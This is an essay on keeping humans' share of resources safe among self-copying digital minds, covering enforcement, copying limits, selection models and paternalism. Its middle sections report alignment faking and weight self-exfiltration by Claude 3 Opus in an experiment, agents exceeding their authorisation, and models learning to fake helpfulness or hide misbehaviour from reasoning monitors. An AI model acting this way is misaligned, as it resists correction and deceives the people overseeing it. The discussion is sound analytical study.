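Bostrom and Shulman think a group might more easily build enforcement bots for its own internal use, because it can trust its own engineers. Humans could build such a bot to protect themselves, but it would have to match the digital minds it guarded against, and those minds could reasonably regard it as a weapon. Bostrom and Shulman also expect AI to be more useful for enforcing agreements than for reaching them. Even with a perfect treaty bot, humans and digital minds could still threaten each other over what it should enforce.

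### Enforcers who never change their minds

Human judges, soldiers and police retire, and their successors may see the law differently. A digital society could staff its courts and police with exact copies of a mind committed to its constitution, so that a judge a century from now would hold the same view of human property as the first one. Georgia ignored the Supreme Court over the Cherokee treaties, but it would have found officials committed to those treaties much harder to ignore.

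The same method would work for almost any purpose. Bostrom and Shulman say that copied minds could uphold minority rights, for example, or tyrannical rule, or the renunciation of war. A despot with an army of copies of one loyal soldier would not need to please generals or the public, and nobody could persuade part of the army to mutiny. He would not face the threat of removal that, according to North and Weingast, kept English kings to their settlement. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want several groups in society to jointly supervise and control any autonomous military force.

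Copied enforcers could also preserve mistakes. The original US Constitution required states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and copies of an official committed to that text would still be returning them. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making many specific permanent choices early, above all choices that could remove the will to reverse them. A safer constitution would make only a few protections hard to change, such as the ban on taking the human share and the minimum standard of living. Changes to these might need the consent of both sides, as changes to Åland's autonomy do.

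Exact copies also share every weakness. An attacker who found one flaw could take over all the courts and barracks at once. Bostrom and Shulman note that someone who replaces a population of digital minds can keep the hardware intact, so the attacker would gain a working army. Enforcers of several unrelated designs would be safer, though they would agree less often about what the law meant. A society could also store early versions of its enforcers and wake them to approve or veto changes to later ones, a safeguard that Bostrom and Shulman suggest for altered minds in general. But the old versions would understand less of the changes as the later minds became more complex.

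### A majority that wants humans to keep their share

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve an outcome that is good for them and for humans. Developers would give most new minds a protective norm, a value that leads them not to interfere with humans' share or freedom. These minds would hold most of the votes and most jobs in courts, factories and armies. When they designed the next generation, they would pass the norm on.

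A treaty bot is a separate guard, so would-be thieves can try to outwit it. Stealing would be harder if the workers and soldiers they needed did not want to rob humans. A norm against robbing humans could protect humans even where self-interest would not, as when digital minds can agree to rob only humans without fear of being next. A mind that ruled alone would need to hold the norm itself, since no majority could restrain it.

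The minds' own welfare also matters for stability, because miserable minds would have a reason to support any upheaval that promised them a change. On the earlier invented figures, a good enough digital life costs $10 a year, so keeping the digital majority content would be cheap while the population was limited. Bostrom and Shulman also advise developers to avoid creating minds whose wishes strongly conflict with those of the existing population.

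Approval alone would not protect humans. If 99% of a trillion digital minds supported the arrangement, the other 10 billion would still outnumber humanity, so supporters would have to care enough to give something up to stop them. Some opponents might belong to groups whose members would willingly sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. Threatening individuals would not deter them, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the group's aims or whoever created its members. Even a norm that its holders cared enough to enforce might weaken over many generations of competition.

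### Whether designers may choose what minds want

Almost nobody objects when parents teach their children to respect other people's rights. Shulman and Bostrom observe that more people would object to writing the same attitude into a child's genes, even if the method were safe, available to everyone and free from abuse. The designer would be acting before the child had a mind or will of her own.

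They cite two critics of genetic enhancement. In *The Future of Human Nature*, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a child can question her upbringing and later reject it, but cannot do the same with a genetic design, so she may find it hard to see herself as the author of her own life. Michael Sandel, in *The Case Against Perfection*, doubts that autonomy is the main issue, because nobody chooses their own genes. He objects to the parents' drive for mastery, which leaves them less able to accept a child as a gift.

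Shulman and Bostrom answer that digital minds may differ from children in two ways. One is that a machine mind may have no default design. An embryo has genes even if its parents choose none of them, but a programmer must choose some objective and training method to create a mind at all, so she might as well choose ones with better consequences. This is a good reply to Sandel, because a programmer starting from nothing has no gift to refuse. It does not make every choice acceptable, since she could still give the mind wishes that benefit her at its expense.

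The reply also fails for emulations of particular people. An emulation does have a default, which is whatever the original person wanted. A technician who added a wish to protect human property would alter someone's existing character, and would need at least that person's informed consent.

The other difference is that a digital mind could be free of inner conflict. A genetically engineered person might have deeper wishes that clash with the implanted one, and might sacrifice too much out of guilt. A digital mind could have a unified set of wishes, or a concern for humans so light that it never interfered with its other aims. This answers the worry that the mind would suffer, but a perfectly contented slave might have no inner conflict either. Bostrom and Shulman hold that giving AIs specific motives is not generally wrong, but that consent does not reliably protect an AI if somebody engineered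 it to consent. They also fear that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the arrangement would be fair to a mind that lacked the implanted wish. Digital minds would give up almost nothing by leaving humans 0.01% of resources, and the law already expects people to leave each other's property alone whether they want to or not. But a mind that worked without pay would lose most of what it could have had, and its enthusiasm would not make that fair. The case for designing protective norms is therefore strongest when the human share is small and digital minds have secure rights of their own.

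Developers could meet part of Habermas's objection by telling each mind what they had done and letting it remove the norm after reflection. But the more freely a mind can remove its concern for humans, the weaker the guarantee. Humans who want both a binding limit and digital minds that are the authors of their own lives will have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

### A contract without coercion

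In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) says that AI developers tell their systems to adopt a set of values or face alteration or deletion, and argues that this is the wrong approach. The threat works only on a system that tries to preserve itself, and only while its developers stay ahead of it. A capable system will learn to look obedient until it can escape.

Her main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues with the language model Claude 3 Opus. The researchers told the model about new training that conflicted with its values and gave it a private space to reason, where it wrote that expressing its real view on animal welfare might lead its developer to change its values. In one setting, it tried to copy its own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) in 35–80% of cases, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training. The researchers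 built these situations to see whether the behaviour would appear, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Sekatskaya proposes a social contract that would give sufficiently advanced digital agents legal personhood and at least two rights. The law would treat deleting them as a crime, and they would own their weights and the computing power they need to exist. In return they would pay taxes and answer for their crimes. The two sides would extend rights and relax controls gradually, as each earned the other's trust.

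Like Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein, she thinks that agents with secure rights would have less reason to rebel. She also gives reasons why they might stay loyal. Some may have made human-friendly values part of their identity, and she compares them to a decent person who refuses a pill that would stop her caring about babies, even for a reward. Rival agents would also police each other, and their goals would probably vary, because they learned from the whole of human culture. A war would endanger the power grids and chip supplies that keep them running.

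The supply-chain argument weakens as robots take over supply chains. Sekatskaya accepts that an advanced system might eventually automate everything, but replies that going to war would still risk the system's survival for little gain. That risk shrinks as humans grow weaker, which is the problem Fearon describes. Mutual policing should work well against an agent that threatens other agents, but less well against a coalition that wants only human property. So the contract, like the supermajority, depends heavily on the agents' values.

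Her right to continuity would also make copying more consequential. If nobody may delete a digital mind and each one is entitled to computing power, every new copy has a permanent claim on resources. A population that doubled every month for a year would be 4,096 times larger and could not lawfully shrink without its members' consent. Sekatskaya leaves open how to count agents that can copy themselves, so her contract would need a rule on copying before it granted the right.

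She also disagrees with Shulman and Bostrom about designed motives. In her view, developers who rewrite an agent's values without its consent manipulate it and destroy the conditions for free agency. Shulman and Bostrom mainly discuss wishes that designers choose before a mind exists. The two views could fit together if developers chose a mind's values at the start and asked its permission before changing them later. But training shapes a model over a long period, and it may be impossible to say when the model became someone whose permission they needed.

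Sekatskaya admits that no contract can guarantee peace, because conflict is always possible between agents who can choose. The alternative is to build minds with dependable motives, which developers cannot yet do. In 2026 AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond what people had authorised, despite training meant to prevent it. Until developers can distinguish a mind that supports human protections from one that only appears to, humans would take a great risk by giving up the power to shut it down.

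Humans could keep that power for now and still offer AIs something in return. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving copies of early AIs that developers had to restrict for safety, and compensating those AIs once society can reliably enforce laws among AIs. The AIs would have to trust a promise they could not enforce, made by people who might later need nothing from them.

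## Whether protective norms survive growth and competition

A protective norm could die out without any digital mind deciding to reject it, if minds that respect the human share leave slightly fewer copies than minds that don't. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if nobody regulates evolution among digital minds, whatever reproduces best in the very short run will override the values of today's governments and voters.

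### How a small cost adds up

Call each round of copying a generation. Suppose that minds with the norm multiply by a factor that is a fraction e smaller than everyone else's, because they leave humans some resources that the others spend on copies. If minds with the norm outnumber the rest by R₀ to 1 at the start, their odds after n generations are about:

R(n) = R₀ · exp(−e·n)

Overall population growth does not appear in the formula because it multiplies both groups equally. The groups become equal in size when n = ln(R₀)/e. If the norm starts with odds of 10,000 to 1, ln(R₀) is 9.21.

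| Cost of the norm per generation (e) | Generations until the groups are equal | At one generation a week | At one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 92,000 | 1,800 years | 250 years |
| 1% | 920 | 18 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 92 | 21 months | 3 months |

A mind that would otherwise spend everything on copies loses about 0.01% per generation by supporting the compromise share, and about 10% by supporting a 10% share. The smaller share could therefore last a thousand times longer under this kind of competition.

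The decline would be hard to notice for much of that time. If the norm slowed growth by 0.01% per generation, minds with the norm would still make up 99% of the population after 46,000 generations, down from 99.99%.

A few dissenters could also have a strong motive to act early. At odds of 10,000 to 1 they own about 0.01% of resources, the same share that humans own under the compromise policy. Seizing the human share would double their wealth but add almost nothing to digital minds' total wealth. The earlier calculation of when theft is worthwhile divided the proceeds among all digital minds, so it understates the incentive for a small group.

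The formula assumes that the norm puts its holders at a disadvantage in every generation. Leaving a fixed asset such as Earth alone may be closer to a single sacrifice, since the holders start with slightly less and then grow as fast as anyone. A promise to hand over part of all new output reduces what they keep in every generation. The norm could even be an advantage if minds that keep agreements find trading partners more easily.

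### Removing the disadvantage

If the law makes every mind pay for the human share, e falls to zero. Enforcement need not be perfect. If an evader has a chance d of being caught in each generation and then loses a fraction L of its resources, evasion is an advantage only when e is greater than d × L. For a cost of 0.01%, a 1% chance of a 1% fine is enough to cancel the advantage. For a cost of 10%, inspectors who caught half of all evaders in each generation would have to take a fifth of each one's resources. Enforcement also uses resources, so minds that helped with it would be at the same kind of disadvantage unless the levy covered their costs.

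A cap on growth that allows each mind only one successor stops dissenters from turning their savings into extra copies. Dissenters can still become richer, though, and if minds may sell their permits to copy, rich dissenters will buy them. A cap therefore protects the norm best when nobody can transfer a permit.

A norm could also persist if every mind starts with it and every copy is exact, because then there are no dissenters to multiply. But if copying is only nearly exact, that gains surprisingly little time. Suppose one copy in a trillion loses the norm, and minds that keep it multiply 0.01% more slowly per generation. Dissenters would become half the population after about 184,000 generations, only twice as long as if they had started at one in 10,000.

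Engineers would have to make copying errors so rare that none ever happened, which may be possible for accidental damage. A computer can check each copy against the original by comparing their 256-bit fingerprints, which are short numbers calculated from all of the data. A randomly damaged copy would pass this check about once in 10⁷⁷ cases, so even 10²⁵ minds copied a million times each would probably never produce an undetected error.

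An exactly copied mind can still change afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman think important values may be fragile when AI shapes culture and propaganda. If arguments or propaganda led one holder in a thousand to abandon the norm each generation, and nobody went the other way, dissenters would be half the population after about 670 generations, or 13 years at one generation a week. Persuasion could therefore destroy a norm that takes few resources to follow much faster than differences in copying rates could. A society could reset minds to their original state, but that would also erase whatever else they had learned, and few minds would agree to it.

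### When minds multiply faster than resources

A population that grows exponentially by copying will eventually outgrow its supply of matter and energy, even at a low growth rate. A civilisation that expands in every direction at a fixed speed fills a sphere whose volume grows as the cube of its radius. After t years, that volume is growing by about 3/t a year, which is 30% after ten years, 3% after a century and 0.3% after a millennium.

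Competition could be worse in the early years because most of space is empty, so new resources would take years to reach. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away. A population that doubled every month would grow to about two quadrillion times its original size before a ship travelling at the speed of light could arrive there.

Suppose a trillion digital minds begin with 99.99% of the Sun's output, while eight billion humans have the other 0.01%. Each digital mind then has about 80 times as much power as each human. Once there are 80 trillion digital minds, each has as much as each human. If copying continues until each digital mind has only the 20 watts it needs to run, each human has 240 billion times as much. At one doubling a month, digital minds would reach equality with humans after about six months and subsistence in under four years.

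Humans' percentage share would stay the same throughout. But a digital mind that once gave up almost nothing to help much poorer humans would now be barely surviving beside extremely rich ones. It also could not make another copy of itself unless someone else gave up the power needed to run it. The norm might still take only 0.01% of what it has, but more minds would question the norm, and dissenters would find it easier to recruit.

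Digital minds have their own reason to limit copying. If they kept their number at a trillion, each would stay 80 times richer than a human, but any one of them could gain by copying itself while the rest held back. Limits on copying would solve that problem and also protect humans.

### Permits, bonds and shared votes

Shulman and Bostrom consider limits on reproduction by imagining that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. They expect that societies would restrict reproduction, since some people would otherwise have enormous numbers of children they could not support and would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or the state might issue permits under a quota. If people would accept these rules for humans who could reproduce this quickly, the rules may also be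 acceptable for digital minds that can.

On the invented figures used earlier, a good enough digital life costs $10 a year, so eighty years of it would need a bond of $800. A human child at $10,000 a year would need $800,000. It seems reasonable to require $42 billion a year from someone who had a baby every ten minutes, but few people would accept a rule that ordinary parents must find $800,000 before their first child. A rule that treated humans and digital minds equally might therefore leave everyone free to replace themselves and require a bond only for further descendants.

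A society would probably need both bonds and quotas, because they protect different things. A bond makes it likely that each new mind can live well, but the population can keep growing as long as somebody pays for the bonds, and a bond may be too small if crowding raises the price of energy. A quota limits crowding directly and can stop dissenters from outbreeding everyone else, but an employer who wanted cheap labour might still use a free permit to create a mind that lives in misery. Bostrom and Shulman want regulation to stop anyone from creating minds without adequately good lives, partly because firms and states may lack the instincts that make most parents care for their children.

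Voting raises a similar problem, because a mind whose copies doubled in number every day would have more than a trillion after 40 days. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society must then either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. If copies had to share the original's single vote, nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

Sharing would also keep slow breeders in power. If minds with the norm began with 10,000 votes for every vote held by dissenters, they would keep that advantage even after the dissenters outnumbered them. Only a shrinking part of the population would then support the law, and the dissenting majority would have almost no say. With so little support, the law might not survive an uprising.

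Imagining humans in the same position gives a less clear answer here. Most people would probably refuse to let someone win an election by making a thousand clones of herself the week before. They might feel differently about clones who had lived apart for thirty years, with their own jobs and families, and still had a thousandth of a vote each. One compromise would let each copy's vote grow slowly towards a full one, with a cap on how many new votes society adds each year. The rule would also have to cover newly designed minds, or a company could avoid it by altering each copy slightly and calling it new.

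Some digital minds will be created illegally. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies made through illegal mass-replication, to reduce the incentive to make them. They also hold that a being's moral status should not depend on how it came into existence, but they think two beings with the same status may sometimes deserve different treatment. Limiting the copies' power is harder on them than on the offender, and the copies did nothing wrong. Fining the offender, or requiring the offender to support the copies, would be fairer wherever the offender could pay.

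### Losing influence without any hostile minds

Competition can also weaken protections even when every AI does what its owner wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without people. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Even a harsh government needs its subjects alive and able to work. If AI replaced human workers, the protection people get from being needed would disappear.

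Firms would hand decisions to AIs because rivals that did so would be faster and cheaper. People would invest less in skills they expected machines to take over, which would make people even easier to replace. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each loss of influence would make the next harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making individual AIs do what their designers intend would not be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

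The selection formula applies to firms as well as minds. If keeping humans in charge of decisions makes a firm's yearly growth factor 10% smaller, and firms that do so start out outnumbering the others 10 to 1, the two groups would be equal in number after 23 years. Regulation that applied to every firm would remove the disadvantage, just as a universal levy would for minds. But under this argument, the firms that gained most from replacing people would also have the most money to oppose the regulation.

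Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans stay rich but lose most of their influence, while growth makes the economy look healthy. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy world.

The compromise policy deliberately accepts something very like relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues call that an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody becomes poorer, because they picture an economy devoted to goals that mean nothing to humans. Shulman and Bostrom instead picture an economy that supports vast numbers of good lives. Even in that economy, relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment, since a shrinking share of wealth makes it harder for humans to defend what they own.

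*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable. If AI damaged the economic and political systems around it, its supply of money, chips and electricity might fail, and replacement would slow. An interruption would give people time to respond, but it might also be an economic collapse that wiped out their savings.

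### When humans can reward the AIs that help them

A norm that takes resources to follow can spread if those who follow it get something back. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this with lineages of AI instances, such as the many running copies of one family of models. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either uses a fraction c of its replication resources to help humans or uses them all to replicate. With probability p, a shock such as a flaw in shared software disables the whole lineage at once. Humans then repair some instances and try to favour those that helped.

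In the simplest case, humans recognise helpers perfectly and AIs cannot repair themselves. If a fraction f of a lineage helps, its long-run growth rate is a constant plus:

p · ln(f) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − c·f)

A lineage grows fastest in the long run when it helps a fraction f = p/c of the time, where p is the chance of a shock in each cycle and c is the cost of helping. If shocks happen in 2% of cycles and helping costs 10%, the fastest-growing lineage helps 20% of the time. A lineage that never helped would grow faster until the first shock and then disappear. Helping therefore works like insurance, although the AIs in the model don't need to understand it that way.

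The insurance is worth less if humans repair the wrong instances or AIs can do their own repairs. Let s be the probability that humans repair a helper, with 1 − s the probability that they repair an instance that did not help. Let h be the lineage's own repair capacity compared with that of humans. The best fraction becomes:

f = p/c − (1 − p) · (1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)

When the formula gives a negative number, the lineage never helps. With the same shocks and costs, humans who judge correctly 95% of the time get help 15% of the time. If AIs can also do a tenth as much repair as humans can, the figure falls to 4%. Once AIs can do about a fifth as much, humans get no help even if they never make a mistake.

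Lo and Zhao describe several ways this arrangement can break down. A growing AI population can spread a fixed amount of human help so thinly that it no longer matters. If the AIs can keep growing without that help, helping eventually disappears for good. A lineage may also need fewer resources if it invests in its own repairs, and in the model it then stops helping abruptly.

Humans may also stop doing their part. Judging AIs carefully takes effort, and people who make no effort may still share in the benefits. If they share fully, careful judges die out in the model, and the AIs lose their reason to help. This result depends on treating carefulness as an inherited trait. A real government could tax everyone to pay for inspectors, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions may change the outcome.

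Even an AI lineage that keeps helping humans may not help them enough. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow, that other AI activity makes it shrink, and that both effects strengthen as AIs become more numerous. In one set of simulations, the AIs had to help at least 32% of the time for the human population to keep growing. Humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs that started from the same position and differed only in when shocks occurred. In one pair of runs, humans thrived after five early shocks but declined after one, because frequent failures held back the AIs while the human population grew. AIs that could not repair themselves at all could not drive humans to extinction, since the AI population would collapse as its human repairers became fewer.

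Direct control has limits as well. Suppose humans penalise AIs that seem unhelpful but misjudge 10% of them, and that helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking help by 15% and escaping human control by 20%. Genuine helpers then grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a penalised AI's offspring. Below that range, AIs that ignore the rule grow fastest. Above it, helpers lose so much through mistaken penalties that fakers grow fastest. Lo and Zhao point to an experiment in which developers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it. This supports the idea that faking can be advantageous, though it happened during training and not through competition between lineages.

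Control can also create a helpful AI population that does not last. If humans later treated all AIs alike and helping reduced reproduction by 5%, a fully helpful lineage would shrink, relative to an unhelpful one, to about 8% of its starting size within 50 AI generations, which Lo and Zhao count as one human generation. When humans continued to reward helpers, the simulated decline was much slower. Helpful behaviour still averaged 87% or more during the first human generation, and typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to approach its final level, so people could believe they were safe while helpfulness was slowly declining.

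Lo and Zhao stress that the thresholds are theoretical conditions, and the quantities behind them are hard to estimate. Even so, Lo and Zhao's mechanism seems better suited to an early period than to a settled compromise. The model requires humans to do far more repairs than the AIs can do for themselves, and humans who owned 0.01% of resources would have little chance of doing most of the repairs for a digital economy.

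*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) offers a more hopeful model, in which humans and AIs depend on each other under a governing authority and can coexist stably if certain conditions hold. In simulations, moderate governance leads to close cooperation with almost no domination, while too little governance can lead to domination and too much can suppress the development of AI. But because the equations treat governance as a stabilising force, the results show what good institutions could achieve if they lasted, not whether they would survive competition.

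### Freezing the norm, and the mistakes with it

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), argue that AI could make institutions far more durable than any in history. Computers can store a detailed specification of values and correct errors in the record, so successors would not need to rely on memory or reinterpretation. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution to uphold those values and gave it the power to defend itself, it could last for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Such an institution could enforce a levy on every mind and suppress dissenters before they multiplied, so selection could not favor minds that refuse the levy.

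This argument concerns only what is technically possible. The powers involved may never reach the agreement it requires, or they might agree on values that leave humans nothing. But if humans do get their protections written in, the argument counters the worry that no promise could survive thousands of digital generations.

A rule permanently fixed in the first years of digital minds could go wrong in ways its makers did not foresee. If it gave the human share only to biological humans, and most people later chose to become digital, the few who stayed biological might own a ten-thousandth of everything. If it included anyone descended from a human mind, a single emulated person could claim most of the share by making enough copies.

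The damage from such a mistake depends on how much the institution makes permanent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rules are seriously wrong. If they fix only the human share, which is 0.01% of all resources, and an error wastes all of it, the expected loss is 0.0005% of all resources. If they also fix how digital minds may live, reproduce and think, and an error wastes half of what those minds could have had, the expected loss is about 2.5%, or 250 times the human share. But protecting the human share may require some of these broader rules. Limits on copying, for example, restrict one of the most important choices a digital mind can make, and enforcing them means inspecting every computer that could run one.

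A levy on every mind needs less intrusion than a cap on copying, and regular checks could enforce it without freezing anyone's values. Suppose paying the levy costs a mind 0.01% per generation, and officials check payments every 1,000 generations, or about every 19 years at one generation a week. Between checks, the ratio of payers to evaders would fall by about a tenth, from 10,000 to 1 to about 9,000 to 1. Officials could restore it by collecting back taxes worth about a tenth of what the evaders owned. If the levy cost 1% per generation, officials would have to check every ten generations to limit the fall to a tenth.

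Such a system taxes minds whatever they believe, so a mind that argued or even voted for abolishing the human share would gain no advantage over those that supported it. But the system still has to collect from everyone who owes the tax. News that a colony 1,000 light-years away had stopped paying would take 1,000 years to reach Earth, or 52,000 generations at one generation a week.

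## Human self-rule under wiser and more powerful minds

Suppose every digital mind pays its levy, nobody touches the human share, and the minds that protect it wish humans well. A woman living on that share could have excellent health, a large income and centuries ahead of her. She could still be unable to climb a certain mountain because minds that understand the risk far better than she does have closed the path. She would have lost some of her self-rule, the power to make the decisions that shape her own life. Humans as a group could also lose theirs if wiser minds overruled their parliaments for good reasons.

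### Interference for a person's own good

Philosophers call this kind of interference paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will be good for them. Closing a path because climbers set off avalanches above a village is not paternalism, since the aim is to protect the villagers.

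In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Others may warn him, reason with him or plead with him, but the decision is his. Mill imagines an official who sees a man about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe and has no time to warn him. The official may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him decide whether crossing is worth the risk.

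A soft paternalist would stop the man only to find out whether he is acting voluntarily and knows about the danger. If both are true, she must let him go on, even if he intends to die. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back anyway.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill's case against paternalism. One is that interference usually does more harm than good, since even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. The other is that making one's own choices is valuable in itself. The first argument would be weak against a digital mind that had watched a woman all her life and could predict what she would regret. The second doesn't depend on who knows more, so under wiser minds the case against paternalism has to rest almost entirely on it.

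Mill also made a dangerous exception to his principle for children and for what he called "backward states of society", where he thought a despot could rule legitimately if he improved the people. Minds that think a thousand times faster than humans might class all of humanity as backward. But Mill's test was whether people can improve through free discussion, and humans would pass it however far ahead digital minds were. Mill's own career shows the danger of letting rulers apply the test to the people they rule. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years and thought that India's people did not yet pass.

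### The kindly master

Digital minds that accepted Mill's principle would let the woman climb, but philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) think she might still be unfree. Philip Pettit, the best known of them today, defines freedom as non-domination. On his view, a person is unfree if someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if they never use it. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives him an order. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, this slave is free as long as the master stays kind. Pettit thinks he is not free at all, because everything he does depends on the master's permission.

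By Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A law can therefore restrict people without dominating them if they can effectively contest it.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this idea to a superintelligent AI that cares about human welfare. He begins with a remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that computers in control might keep humans as pets "if we're lucky". Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's reasoning in steps, which come to this:

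1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligent AI would be able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, and so would dominate them.
4. So people should not want such an AI to exist.

Sparrow concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do it at all. He defends the third step of his argument against several replies. An AI that interfered only for people's good would be a benevolent dictator. An AI that first asked people what they wanted would be better, but they could not remove it if it stopped listening, and he regards citizens' capacity to overthrow a government as the ultimate check on its power. An AI that never wanted to harm anyone would still have the power to. Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests,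 and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. The limit would also fix the AI's idea of human interests, which might come to differ from people's own.

### Whether superior power always dominates

Sparrow writes as if AI were a single agent. In a society of many digital minds, different groups could run the courts, the police and the power supply, so that no one mind could interfere with the woman whenever it liked. All of them acting together still could, but any citizen's neighbours today could also overpower her if they all agreed to. If that possibility were enough for domination, nobody would ever have been free, and we could not use the concept to distinguish a slave from a citizen. Åland's 30,000 people could not resist the Finnish army, yet few would say that Finland dominates them, because so many things would have to go wrong before it sent the army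 in.

The comparison with existing states is limited because citizens can bring a government down by withdrawing the work and taxes it depends on. Humans who owned 0.01% of resources could not do this to a digital state. They could contest its decisions only if other digital minds, or treaty bots, enforced a court's rulings. The woman's freedom would then depend on how independent those enforcers were of the minds she was complaining about.

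Designing digital minds so that they cannot form certain wishes could also help. Sparrow questions whether such a being would count as an agent. Luck replies that most adults cannot form a genuine wish to torture a child for fun, and they are agents. A protective norm this deep would restrict what digital minds can do, not only what they happen to want. But if they could remove the norm whenever they chose, humans would be back in the position of the slave with the kindly master.

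Luck's main reply is that people should not want as much freedom as possible. He replaces the AI in Sparrow's argument with an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. Humans could not overthrow God, so Sparrow's reasoning implies that people should not want God to exist. Anyone who would welcome God's existence must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck then imagines future humans, corrupted by luxury, who plan to destroy alien civilisations before these can become rivals. He argues that a future where a friendly AI stops them is better than one where it cannot act against human wishes. So he proposes that people should want "optimal" freedom, as much as they can have while someone is still able to interfere when it is right to do so. He finds a precedent in the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view that parents must keep some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would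 deprive children of adequate care and intimacy.

Luck concludes too much from the alien example. The humans in it are about to harm others, and Mill would also allow force to stop them, but that is no reason to let an AI keep the woman off her mountain. A republican could add that anyone with the power to prevent atrocities should still answer to a court where humans can speak. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

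On the earlier figures, Sparrow's alternative would also give up a future in which each person has nearly two billion times the energy she uses now and trillions of digital minds could live well. Sparrow grants that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he says the benefits would have to be spectacular. If digital minds already existed, preventing any of them from becoming stronger than humans would require humans to inspect and restrict them at will, which would make humans their masters.

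Pettit holds that non-domination comes in degrees. A society can therefore compare arrangements by how much unchecked power over people each one allows, and which of their choices that power affects.

### Three cases

Digital minds that wished humans well could leave a decision entirely to the humans involved. They could offer to step in but let humans veto the intervention. Or they could override humans whenever the digital minds judged it best.

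| Case | Non-intervention | Human veto | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman wants to make a dangerous climb | She goes, perhaps without knowing the risk | The minds warn her and rescue her if she falls, unless she has refused rescue | The minds close the mountain |
| A community harms its own children | The parents decide everything | A human court decides whether outsiders may act | The minds remove the children when they see fit |
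| Humans vote to sell their protections | The sale binds even those who voted against it | A large minority or the next generation can block it | The minds refuse every sale |

In the climbing case, the woman's own veto is the best policy, provided somebody tells her the risk first. If she believes the slope is stable when it isn't, stopping her long enough to correct the mistake respects what she wants. If she knows one climber in a hundred dies there and wants to go anyway, only a judgement that her aims are mistaken could justify stopping her.

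If people lived longer, a guardian would be more tempted to override their choices. Suppose an activity kills one in 10,000 of the people who do it each year, roughly an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads. A year of it shortens expected life by about a day and a half for someone with 40 years left, and by six months for someone with 5,000 years left. As medicine improved, a guardian that cared only about lifespan would forbid more and more of ordinary life, with driving and swimming banned as well as climbing.

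Mill's principle protects what adults do to themselves, so it does not allow parents to harm their children. It is hard to settle what counts as harm and who should decide.

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered the case of three Amish and Mennonite parents who had stopped sending their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade. Wisconsin required attendance until 16. Six of the seven justices who took part joined an opinion that the law violated the families' freedom of religion. Justice Douglas dissented in part because he thought the children's own wishes should count. Three colleagues explicitly disagreed with him (Foster 2009, *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*). One of them, Justice Stewart, said that nothing in the record suggested the children's beliefs differed from their parents'. According to Morgan (1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*),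 Justice White pointed out that many Amish children leave as adults and have to make their way in the wider world.

The case concerned a year or two of schooling, so it supports leaving a community alone when the harm is moderate and the practice is central to its way of life. Digital minds might see even ordinary human parenting as a more serious harm. If medicine offered 500 years of life, parents who let their daughter age naturally and die at 80 would deprive her of 420 years. If the standard of harm rose with whatever digital minds could provide, every human parent would fail it, and overriding them would stop human families from raising their own children. A fixed standard would avoid this, and human courts could apply it. Luck similarly says it would be wrong to stop a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop one who burns the child with a cigarette.

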